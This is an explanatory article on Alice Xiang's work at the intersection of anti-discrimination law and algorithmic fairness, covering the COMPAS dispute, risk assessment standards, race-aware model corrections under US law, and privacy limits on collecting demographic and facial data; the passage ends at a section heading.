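# Alice Xiang on Fairness Law and Technical AI Ethics

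## Who is Alice Xiang, and what problem does her work address?

Alice Xiang is a lawyer and statistician who studies bias in algorithms and heads AI governance at Sony Group. Her work addresses the risks developers face when they try to measure and correct that bias. Anyone who wants to know whether an algorithm makes more mistakes about women than about men has to know which people in the data are women, and correcting the difference usually means using that information again. Sex, like race and age, is a protected attribute, which means anti-discrimination law forbids treating people unfavourably because of it. Developers who collect such data take on privacy risks, and those who use it in decisions may face discrimination claims. In her 2021 law review article *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang described the result as a stalemate in which the public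 and policymakers demand action against biased algorithms, but companies hold back because acting might increase their liability.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting a job applicant for being a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification, such as a strength test for a desk job. Lawyers disagree about the purpose of these rules. Some favor anti-classification, the principle that decisions should not sort people by protected attributes, whatever the purpose. Others favor anti-subordination, the principle that law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering group membership. A developer who uses data on sex to stop a hiring model from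 penalizing women advances anti-subordination but may well violate anti-classification, which Xiang regards as the Supreme Court's dominant approach in recent years.

### From data science to law

Xiang studied economics and statistics at Harvard and development economics at Oxford. In 2014, she was building her first commercial machine-learning model as a data scientist at a technology company. In Sony AI's 2024 interview *Sights on AI*, she recalled knowing that her data had biases and gaps but having no guidelines for assessing them. That experience led her to attend Yale Law School. She has also worked as legal counsel to technology companies.

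Her first job in AI ethics was at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, civil society groups and academic labs. She was a research scientist there in 2019 and later led its research on fairness, transparency and accountability. As a visiting scholar at Tsinghua University, she taught a course that connected algorithmic fairness and law to causal inference, which uses statistics to estimate what would have happened if one factor had been different. According to *Alice Xiang*, a biography on the machine-learning media site TWIML, she has also been a General Chair of FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

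In May 2021, Xiang wrote in *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* that she had "recently joined" Sony AI, the group's research arm, though in the 2024 interview she said her laboratory there was created in 2020. She was then Sony's Global Head of AI Ethics, but by June 2026 AI Magazine (2026) listed her as Global Head of AI Governance, as does Sony AI's profile page, *Alice Xiang*. She still directs a research laboratory, whose best-known product is FHIBE, an image dataset for testing bias that her team built with the consent of the people shown.

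### The COMPAS dispute

The research field she entered grew largely out of an argument about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In practice, its makers and critics measure reoffending by new arrests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the tool's scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that its false positive rate was roughly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people marked as high risk among those who did not reoffend.

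Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, pointed out in response that among defendants the tool marked high risk, about the same share of black and white people went on to reoffend, and that the shares were also similar among those marked low risk. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Equal false positive rates and predictive parity are both measures of group fairness, a family of definitions that require some rate to be equal across groups.

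Both sides could be right about the numbers. Take an invented tool that sorts 1,000 people from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 500 | 300 |
| New arrest among those marked high risk | 375 (75%) | 225 (75%) |
| Marked low risk | 500 | 700 |
| New arrest among those marked low risk | 125 (25%) | 175 (25%) |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| Marked high risk among those with no new arrest | 125 (25%) | 75 (12.5%) |

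A high-risk label means a 75% chance of a new arrest in either group, so the vendor's defence holds. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are twice as likely as those in group B to have been labelled high-risk, so ProPublica's complaint also holds. The overall rate of new arrests is 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *v* the share of high-risk people with a new arrest, and *m* the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had marked as low risk. Then:

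false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* is the same for both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates can match only if *m* differs, so the tool misses a larger share of future arrests in one group than in the other. As Xiang recounts, researchers soon proved that a tool cannot have both predictive parity and equal rates of both kinds of error unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Somebody therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and that decision cannot be made mathematically. The whole argument also assumed that arrest records accurately show who offends. If *p* differs between groups because police treat them differently, a tool can satisfy either measure and still be wrong about who offends.

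### What the Partnership on AI asked of courts

Xiang worked on this problem at the Partnership on AI. California had passed Senate Bill 10, which would replace cash bail with risk assessment tools for deciding whom to detain before trial. The law prompted the Partnership to publish its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in April 2019. The report set ten minimum requirements for using such tools.

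Several of the ten demands concern the statistics. Training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Developers must measure and reduce bias in the model. They must also predict different outcomes separately. Many pretrial tools combine the risk of missing a court date with the risk of a new arrest, although a text message or a lift to court may prevent a missed date without reducing the risk of arrest. The Partnership also asked that the judges and lawyers who read the scores get predictions they can interpret, estimates of uncertainty, and training in the tools' limits. The remaining demands are for governments, which should make sure that the tools reflect public policy goals and that records are kept so defendants can contest a score. Governments should also open designs and training data to outside review and audit the tools after deployment.

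The requirement on bias reflects the fact that removing race from the data does not remove racial bias. Other variables, such as postcode, can act as proxies for race. The Partnership illustrated this with car insurance. Suppose that people who drive to parties have more accidents, and that an insurer records only how often its customers drive at night. Using this data, the insurer will charge night-shift workers more, though their work has nothing to do with the added risk. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how many of a defendant's friends have ever been arrested, and the answer can also act as a proxy for race.

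The Partnership described three possible remedies: equalising false positive rates, making scores mean the same thing in every group, or using causal inference to keep only the acceptable paths connecting race to the prediction. It endorsed none of them outright and suggested comparing the results of several. All three depend on sorting people into racial groups at some stage, which anti-classification forbids.

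The Partnership firmly opposed courts using the tools alone to detain anyone or prolong detention, though it thought using them to release more people automatically might be reasonable. Its members disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify detention without an individual hearing. A flawed tool may still improve on a flawed judge, and the Partnership accepted that comparison where politics or legislation leaves no other choice. Wherever possible, it wanted legislators to compare the tools with other reforms instead, some of them cheaper and simpler. Arnold Ventures, which had itself promoted pretrial risk assessment, agreed with the principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It continued to defend validated tools, however, pointing to the unfairness of existing practices such as fixed bail schedules.

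The report names no individual authors; the Partnership on AI's staff wrote it with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations. But Xiang was one of the people who spoke publicly about it. The Partnership's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), quotes her warning that automated decisions about liberty might entrench inequality. In an interview with VentureBeat, she explained why the Partnership chose criminal justice as a first subject and said that no available tool met the requirements. She added that the tools' promoters had wanted to repair broken systems and had not acted from animus. Vanian's *Law Enforcement Shouldn’t Rely Entirely on A.I* (2019), in Fortune, reports that Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, also presented the findings to the press.

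### Who reads the explanations?

Defendants can't easily use a right to contest a score if they can't find out what produced it. By 2019, researchers had developed many techniques for explaining a model's predictions, and companies often presented explainability as a route to transparency. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues examined who was using these techniques in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). The first author, Umang Bhatt, was a research fellow at the Partnership.

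The team drew on interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, a company represented among the authors, led about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so people came from about twenty organisations, mostly members of the Partnership, and described what their organisations had deployed. About a third of this group were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

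Explanations mostly went to engineers debugging models they had built. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the next most common audience. The people affected by the decisions seldom saw any explanations. The most common technique gave each input an importance score, often using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the gain. A bank's risk analysts could then check whether a credit model relied on the factors a human would use.

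Bhatt and colleagues found practical reasons why the explanations stayed inside the organisation. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The calculation was too slow to run for each customer, and when it did finish, many of the influential cases were unusual ones that affected everyone's premium but resembled no other customer. Other explanations exposed accidental correlations that experts did not trust, or risked leaking private training data. The Partnership on AI's summary of the study, *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals*, concludes that organisations should first decide whom an explanation is for and what that person needs to know.

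The interviewees came largely from the Partnership's own network, so the study cannot reliably estimate how common each practice was. Its evidence is also from 2019. It does show that an organisation could truthfully advertise an explainable model while giving no explanation to a person who was refused a loan.

### Is an arrest a fair measure of an offence?

The Partnership on AI's demand that data measure the right thing is hard to meet in criminal justice. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so toolmakers use arrests as a proxy. This proxy is well known to be distorted for drug offences. The Partnership cited evidence that black Americans were much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession, despite similar rates of use. Many researchers therefore turned to violent crime, where police have less discretion, and treated those arrests as nearly free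 of racial bias.

Xiang tested that assumption with a team led by Riccardo Fogliato of Carnegie Mellon University in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), a study part-funded by the Partnership. The team took incidents that police in 16 states had reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016 and kept those with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white. That left about 3.5 million incidents, from simple assault to murder. For each type of crime, they compared the share of incidents that ended in an arrest.

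Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender, the opposite of the gap that critics of policing might expect. The figures were 36% and 19% for robbery, and 62% and 44% for aggravated assault. The differences were smaller for rape (27% and 25%) and murder (73% and 67%).

Geography accounts for much of this. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were black, compared with 54% and 57% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points because so many of the black offenders were in Memphis, where arrests were less common. In most of the states, agencies that dealt with larger shares of black offenders tended to make arrests less often. Fogliato and colleagues suggested that police may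 put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that communities with long experience of police misconduct may cooperate less. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute. It isn't possible to tell from the data which of these explanations is right.

The team then used regression to compare incidents with similar circumstances. For robbery, the odds of arrest were still about 27% higher for white offenders; for the two kinds of assault the difference shrank to 3% or 4%, and for rape and murder it was not statistically significant. The team doubted even these figures, because the association between race and arrest changed in size and sometimes in direction when they re-estimated the model on differently weighted samples. Being white was typically associated with higher odds of arrest when the victim was white, but the association was weaker or negative when the victim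 was black. A single number for "the effect of race" would therefore be misleading, and Fogliato and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had relied on similar models.

A risk assessment tool trained on new arrests will tend to underestimate the danger posed by offenders in places like Memphis, where most assaults end without an arrest. Correcting for that could raise the scores of black defendants, and the team warned that a careless correction might widen the disparities in a tool's output. The study did not examine drug enforcement, so its findings can't be used to excuse bias there. It also covers only crimes known to the police, and according to one national survey, victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. It counts most Hispanic people as white.

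The FBI database also lacks the information needed to build a sound correction. It has no identifiers for offenders, so researchers cannot track a person across offences, and it gives little indication of why a case ended without an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues noted that the law may require a correction to target a specific source of bias, such as a discriminatory policing strategy, but researchers cannot isolate one with these data.

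## Can a developer lawfully use race or sex to correct a biased algorithm?

In the United States, the answer depends on how the developer uses race or sex. Testing whether a model makes more mistakes about one group is unlikely to be illegal, but setting a lower pass mark for one race very likely is. Many corrections that engineers have proposed fall between these two, and Xiang wrote about them in three papers between 2019 and 2021. She first told computer scientists that they had misread the law, then looked for precedents that might cover their methods, and finally proposed that engineers and judges both reason about cause and effect.

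### Legal terms in machine learning

In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then her colleague at the Partnership on AI, showed that computer scientists had borrowed legal terms and changed their meaning. Machine-learning papers often described disparate treatment as the use of a protected attribute as a model input. In law, disparate treatment depends on whether somebody acted with discriminatory intent, and a model has no intentions.

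The same papers described disparate impact as any difference in outcomes between groups. In court, after a plaintiff shows such a difference, the defendant can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory way of meeting it. Some computer scientists also defined affirmative action as making the people selected match the population's demographics, which is close to the racial quotas the Supreme Court has forbidden. They tended to write about protecting minorities, although US law on race and sex protects everyone, and white men brought several of the landmark cases.

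These misreadings matter in practice because a measure of bias that doesn't match the legal test may be useless as evidence, and a method for removing bias may itself be illegal.

### The 20-point problem

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) considered the risk that correcting a biased algorithm might be illegal. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, and Xiang contributed equally to the paper. They focused on government bodies, which must obey the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution. A government that classifies people by race, even with good intentions, must pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test.

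In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system as too mechanical. The system admitted applicants who scored at least 100 points out of 150, and it gave 20 points to every applicant from an underrepresented minority. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the admissions policy of Michigan's law school, which considered race as one factor in each application but gave it no stated weight.

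One common way to correct a lending model is to set a different cut-off score for each group, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. If the cut-offs are 620 and 600, the lender would make the same decisions by adding 20 points to every score in the second group and using 620 for everyone. Ho and Xiang expected courts to notice the resemblance to *Gratz*.

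They did not think better statistics would make the lender's approach lawful. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court rejected a higher minimum drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of the young men concerned for drink-driving and only 0.18% of the young women. A developer also could not rely on *Grutter* by saying that race was only one of hundreds of inputs, since the system in *Gratz* had also considered many factors. Xiang later added that there is no mathematical difference between giving race some weight and awarding points for it. A programmer has to specify the weight, whereas an admissions officer can leave it unstated, so the two Michigan decisions together favor those who keep secret how much race counts.

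Ho and Xiang found a better basis in cases about public contracts, where courts had accepted explicit numbers. Some governments adjusted bids so that a minority-owned firm could win with a higher price. To defend such a programme, a government needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it helped cause the disparity. It usually compares minority firms' share of the qualified bidders with their share of the contracts. The size of the remedy must fit the evidence. When a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department programme that adjusted prices, it objected to the quality of the studies and did not rule out price adjustments in general.

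Under this approach, Michigan could have defended its bonus by showing that its own discrimination, perhaps through preferences for the children of alumni, had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. This gives developers a way to decide how large a correction should be, which most definitions of fairness don't provide.

The approach also leaves a lot of bias uncorrected. If a public agency trains a hiring model on a technology company's records, the model may reproduce the company's discrimination even though the agency itself has not discriminated. Ho and Xiang acknowledged this. The legal scholar Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, doubted that the approach would often work even where an agency was at fault, because few governments would volunteer evidence that exposed them to lawsuits.

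### Why not leave race and sex out?

In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule that would have protected housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. HUD dropped this safe harbour from the final rule in 2020, saying it was too early to deal with algorithms directly. Xiang thought the proposal was badly mistaken. A model can combine many weak proxies into a good guess at someone's race, so removing the close ones may achieve little.

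Leaving out an attribute can also give the remaining inputs too much importance, as with night driving in the Partnership on AI's insurance example. Xiang imagines a hospice-referral model whose data shows women weighing less and dying less often than men. Without sex as an input, the model exaggerates the link between weight and death.

In another invented example, reckless drivers choose red cars because they are flashy, while some Asian drivers choose them because red is a lucky colour. An insurer whose model uses only the car's colour will overcharge these Asian drivers. Adding race to the model makes its predictions fairer and more accurate.

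HUD had said its proposal applied *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court required "robust causality" between the defendant's policy and the disparity. But Xiang and Raji had already pointed out that a list of a model's inputs is little evidence of what caused a disparity.

### Fixing a model after finding bias

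A developer who discovers a disparity late faces another obstacle, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and then discarded the results because no black candidate would have been promoted. White and Hispanic firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment because it lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

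Some scholars concluded that developers may not correct a model once they have seen its results. Xiang read *Ricci* more narrowly. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for that exam, whereas people rarely make any effort to supply the data used to train a model, and developers revise models all the time. The Court also did not object to the city's efforts to design a fair exam with race in mind. Kim reads the case similarly. On this view, an employer is safer changing a model for future applicants than throwing out results people have relied on. Xiang still considered it very uncertain how the Court would treat a developer who corrected a disparity without waiting for a lawsuit.

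### Correcting a promotion record

Xiang's own proposal uses causal inference. US statutes forbid decisions made "because of" race or sex, so a court already has to ask whether the decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. She argued that a developer could use data on race or sex to estimate and remove its effect on decisions, and could then claim that the resulting decisions were neutral. Group fairness methods are harder to defend because they equalise rates across groups regardless of what caused the gap, which courts may regard as racial balancing.

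She describes a company that wants to train a promotion model on past decisions but finds that its managers promoted women less often than men with similar records. The developer could model how managers treated men, apply that model to the women, and train the promotion model on the corrected history. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | People | Past promotion rate | Promoted | Promoted at men's rates |
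|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with high reviews | 50 | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| Men with low reviews | 50 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Women with high reviews | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| Women with low reviews | 60 | 10% | 6 | 12 |

The company promoted 40 of the 100 men and 22 of the 100 women. If it had promoted women at the same rates as men with the same reviews, it would have promoted 36 women. Equal overall rates would require promoting 40. So 14 of the 18 missing promotions are due to the company treating women differently from men with the same reviews, and the other four are due to women's lower reviews.

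The causal method corrects the 14 that result from the company's own discrimination, the kind courts are most willing to let an institution remedy. Adding the last four would mean balancing the groups for its own sake. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), the Supreme Court held that discrimination by society at large is too vague a reason for a racial remedy, and a company that tried to close the whole gap would probably face a similar objection.

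Whether it is morally right to stop at 36 depends on why women got lower reviews. If managers gave women lower marks for equally good work, the reviews are wrong and 36 is too low. If the marks are accurate, women may still have scored lower because they do more childcare. Xiang distinguishes measurement errors from real differences that society has produced, and thinks correcting the errors will meet less resistance. She does not claim to know how far an algorithm should make up for the real differences.

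The correction may also deprive somebody of a promotion. If the company promoted women at the men's rates, it would promote 76 people instead of 62. If there are still only 62 posts and the company fills them in the same proportions, it will promote about 33 men and 29 women, which is seven fewer men than before. A man who missed out might sue, saying that the company had rewritten its records because of sex. Xiang answers that the developer used sex only to stop the model from learning an old bias, and that the new model need not consider it. That is a good argument, but a judge committed to anti-classification could reject it. Xiang herself points out that in *Inclusive Communities* the Court urged judges to prefer race-neutral remedies.

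### Can you change only a person's sex?

Some critics reject the comparison itself. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that race is a social category whose meaning depends on history and on how people treat one another, so one can't switch a person's race while holding the rest of the person constant. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly argued in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that some characteristics that causal diagrams show as effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. If managers praise a man for being forceful and mark a woman down for it, it's unclear what it would mean to change her sex and keep her behaviour the same.

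Xiang agrees that the question "Would she have been hired if she had been born male?" may have no answer, since the applicant's education and career might have been different, and some would say she'd be a different person. Xiang therefore asks what would have happened if the company had perceived the applicant as a man. Researchers can test this by sending employers identical CVs under different names, as a well-known experiment did with names such as Emily and Jamal.

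Asking about perception makes the counterfactual much clearer, but somebody still has to judge which differences between two candidates count as part of their sex or race and which count as qualifications. The question also leaves out whatever happened to the woman before she applied. Xiang sees this as partly an advantage, because it separates the company's responsibility from society's, as the law requires.

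The estimate can still be wrong, because companies can't assign sex at random and a developer working from ordinary records must assume that nothing important is missing from them. If the managers in the promotion example had also considered length of service, and the men had served longer, that might explain some of the 14 missing promotions. Xiang wants courts to examine such assumptions, and sees it as a strength of causal methods that developers have to state them.

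### Is the correction discrimination at all?

Kim thinks that Ho and Xiang were wrong to begin by looking for a precedent that would excuse these corrections, because doing so conceded that the corrections discriminate against white people, and many do not. An employer may advertise a job more widely to attract a more diverse group of applicants, and courts do not regard this as discrimination against the white men who then face more competition. By the same reasoning, a developer may discard supervisors' ratings that undervalue black employees, or collect more data about a group that the dataset underrepresents.

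Kim agrees that reserving a set share of successful outcomes for each group would probably be illegal. She is more permissive than many lawyers about models that use a person's race when making a prediction. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, and a model needs to know a defendant's race to account for that. She adds that there is no single correct baseline to compare with the adjusted model. Even a different random sample of the training data can change who is selected, so a rejected applicant can't easily prove that they would have succeeded without the adjustment.

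Xiang's case is strongest for choices about data and about what a model should predict, because these don't involve making decisions about individuals based on race. It is weaker when the model uses each applicant's race, since a rejected applicant can then point to race as the input that changed their score.

Kim's article also casts doubt on Xiang's claim that finding an equally accurate but fairer algorithm is "a tall order" because developers have already optimised the original for accuracy. This matters because a plaintiff in a disparate-impact case may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer equally well. Kim describes a healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs. Less money is spent on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated black patients' needs. When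 researchers made it predict chronic illness instead, it remained about as accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Kim and others argued that such alternatives are common. They reasoned that many different models usually perform a task about equally well and that some produce smaller disparities, so companies should have a duty to search for those. Xiang's work gives this argument some support. Her red-car example describes a model that becomes fairer and more accurate at once, and Ho and Xiang had argued that models blind to race can often be improved in both fairness and accuracy.

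Her pessimism is justified if the original model is already as good as the data allow and nobody may change what it predicts. Plaintiffs may also struggle to build an alternative because the company usually holds the data and code they would need. If the alternative uses race as an input, the company can argue that adopting it would be illegal.

### The law since 2023

Xiang wrote all three papers before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. In June 2023 the Supreme Court held that the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Supreme Court Decides Students for Fair Admissions* (2023). Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for courts to measure. He also reasoned that when places are limited,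 favouring some applicants disadvantages others. That reasoning applies equally to loans or promotions with different cut-offs for each race. The Court did not formally overrule *Grutter*, but a developer can no longer expect diversity to justify a racial preference.

The majority kept the remedial rationale, but only for specific, identified discrimination that had violated the Constitution or a statute. Ho and Xiang had therefore chosen the stronger of the two lines of cases, though their example of alumni preferences now looks doubtful, because a preference can disadvantage minority applicants without being illegal. They had also warned that the contracting cases might not last. In July 2023, in *Ultima Services v. Department of Agriculture*, a federal court in Tennessee barred the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain minority groups were disadvantaged when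 it admitted firms to a contracting programme. Kim's argument about data and targets is less vulnerable to the Harvard ruling, because that case concerned universities that considered the race of individual applicants.

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review their pending cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, because Congress wrote them into it in 1991. *Inclusive Communities* also still allows such claims over housing.

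In 2021, Xiang described companies as facing liability whether they left a biased model alone or used race to correct it, and federal agencies were then a threat in both cases. Agencies now pose less of a risk to a company that leaves the model alone, but using race to correct it has become riskier in court.

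## Why is bias hard to measure without invading privacy or mislabelling people?

Testing a model for bias is probably lawful in the United States, but most developers lack the data on race they would need to do it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. The Partnership on AI funded the research, and Xiang was the senior author. The team interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or knew their employer's rules on personal data. Most worked for technology companies, and about 80% worked in the US.

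Almost everyone described missing demographic data as a serious obstacle. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had people's age and gender, and often used them to look for bias. Few companies outside hiring, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race. A product manager in social media said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

European privacy law explains part of the gap, even at American companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes race but not age or gender. It doesn't forbid companies to use race in a bias test, but it requires them to collect no more data than they need. Requests for new data often failed when a legal or policy team asked whether the test was necessary.

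Discrimination law is inconsistent about collecting demographic data. US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, while lenders offering other kinds of credit may rarely ask for it, though both must avoid discriminating. Some lenders' compliance teams therefore estimate race from a person's surname and neighbourhood, test each finished model, and return those that fail to the engineers. The engineers never see the estimates, so they may not learn why a model failed.

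In less regulated industries, lawyers worried that a company that found a disparity and had no plan to fix it would create evidence against itself. Fairness teams also had to show that their work would help meet commercial targets, and some abandoned projects that didn't. Other companies feared the publicity. People who already distrusted how a company handled data were unlikely to welcome a question about their race.

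### Which box does a person belong in?

The interviewees said that few users answer optional questions about themselves, and that the answers can be hard to interpret. One platform offered "custom gender" as an option, but choosing it didn't necessarily mean that a person was non-binary. A manager in recruitment complained about official US categories that dated from the 1960s and gave people six boxes for race and two for gender. But adding boxes soon makes the groups too small for statistics. For example, five attributes with four options each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

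Guessing people's race from their names or photographs avoids having to ask them, but many interviewees thought it an affront to privacy and dignity. A guess is occasionally the better measure. When users of a platform discriminate against one another, they act on the race they perceive, which may differ from the one a person would report.

Deleting the data can also make the causes of bias harder to find. One healthcare team's model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of information in Spanish about the infection. It could not have found this if it had removed language from the data to make the model look neutral.

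Andrus and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, so their interviews can't show how common each obstacle is across the industry. They wanted organisations to decide what their fairness work was for, and to give staff the power to act on the results, before asking anyone for data, rather than simply collecting more. During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics of racial health statistics had similarly warned that the figures might be used to blame disadvantaged communities for their own illness unless somebody meant to act on them.

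### Unseen, seen and mis-seen

Photographs make all this harder because a face identifies its owner, whereas a developer can delete the names from a table. *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022) examines the problem in human-centric computer vision, meaning software that detects, recognises or describes people in images. Such software includes camera autofocus and the systems that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians, as well as police facial recognition.

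She calls people "seen" if developers have collected and processed images of them to build such a system. People are "unseen" if the developers used no images of them or of people like them. People are "mis-seen" if the finished system fails to detect them, confuses them with someone else or describes them wrongly.

Many people would prefer that facial recognition not be used on them, but others can use it on them anyway. In 2019, police arrested Nijeer Parks, a black man, after a false facial recognition match. He spent ten days in jail and paid about $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence.

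Attempts to fix such errors can create privacy problems, as IBM's did. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial systems for guessing gender made more mistakes about women and people with darker skin. IBM responded with Diversity in Faces, a more varied set of photographs from Flickr. The photographers had released them under licences that allowed reuse, but the people in them had never agreed to help develop facial recognition. Lawsuits followed, including against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had obtained the dataset. The suits were brought under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's face geometry.

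Collecting images with consent is expensive. Xiang reported that commercial suppliers charged between $6 and $40 per image, so a million images would cost $6 million to $40 million. Apple said it used more than a billion images to develop Face ID. Paid contributors also tend to send posed pictures from one country, which may not prepare a system for crowded streets or bad light. Under the GDPR, people can later withdraw consent, so a developer has to keep enough information to find their pictures again, which is itself a privacy risk.

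Some privacy laws treat being seen without consent as a harm in itself, but they treat being "mis-seen", meaning misidentified or not detected, as a harm only if it leads to another recognised injury, such as a wrongful arrest. Xiang imagines an office worker whose face isn't recognised by her phone or by the systems at her train station, café and workplace, and whose office lights go out because the sensors don't detect her. She probably couldn't sue over any of it. A company lawyer will therefore see more legal risk in collecting faces and racial data to test for bias than in not testing at all.

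### What could rebalance the law?

One remedy Xiang considered was creating exceptions to privacy law. These could be narrow, for example covering only data that companies use solely to audit their systems, or broad enough to cover all images used in development. Xiang thought exceptions had the most serious drawbacks of any remedy she considered, because people would lose control over which technologies their pictures helped to build. The EU created an exception in its AI Act of 2024, which lets developers of high-risk systems process special category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

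She was more hopeful about a trusted third party that would collect images with consent and share them. This would spread the cost and help universities and small companies, which lack the billions of photographs that social networks receive free. But it's unclear who should run it. The US standards agency NIST has tested facial recognition on police mugshots and pictures of exploited children, so a government body would not automatically deserve trust. Microsoft tried buying photographs from the public through its Trove platform, but closed it in 2021 after collecting just over 60,000.

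Technical fixes for these privacy problems were incomplete when Xiang wrote. Software has to find a face before blurring it, which may already count as processing biometric data, and the generators that made synthetic faces had been trained on real ones. Training a model on people's own devices keeps the pictures on those devices, but US courts had not accepted this as a way around BIPA.

Xiang proposes a legal right not to be disproportionately mis-seen. It would extend disparate impact law, which now applies in fields such as employment and housing, to computer vision wherever people encounter it. Regulators could enforce the right with audits, or individuals could sue. Audits seem more practical, since a customer whose phone fails to recognize her face can't tell whether the product works badly for everyone or only for people like her. Either way, somebody would have to set a standard,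 which is hard because a system that matches mugshots well may still fail on blurry security footage.

### Is fairer recognition just better surveillance?

A system that recognises everybody equally well may also be better at tracking everybody, but Xiang argues that surveillance depends much more on how people use a system than on whose pictures went into developing it. To identify a stranger, facial recognition compares the stranger's face with a reference set of known people. Leaving someone out of the training data doesn't keep them out of the reference set, and only makes a false match more likely. She regards bans on police use as reasonable, but thinks bans are unsuitable for software that only detects a pedestrian or focuses a camera.

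A federal court in Washington state made a similar distinction in the litigation over IBM's dataset. It dismissed a claim that Microsoft had unlawfully profited from the photographs by using them to improve its software, but let the equivalent claim against Amazon continue because Amazon might have put the photographs in its product's reference set. Xiang considered that very unlikely, since unnamed faces from Flickr would be useless for identifying anyone.

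Her answer works well for the individual whose photograph a developer has used, but less well for groups. Xiang (2024), in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, discusses the argument that one person's data affects everyone who resembles them, as when a picture of one tattoo helps software spot similar tattoos on other people. She replies that the effect may be good or bad, depending on what the software does and whether those people want it to work on them.

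Accurate recognition can make people less safe. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a project that obtained its subjects' informed consent and then trained a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. Because China persecutes Uyghurs, they would be safer if such a model failed. Xiang's distinction between development and use protects people only where governments restrict harmful uses, and in her 2022 article she deliberately left open which uses they should forbid.

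### When the model makes the pictures

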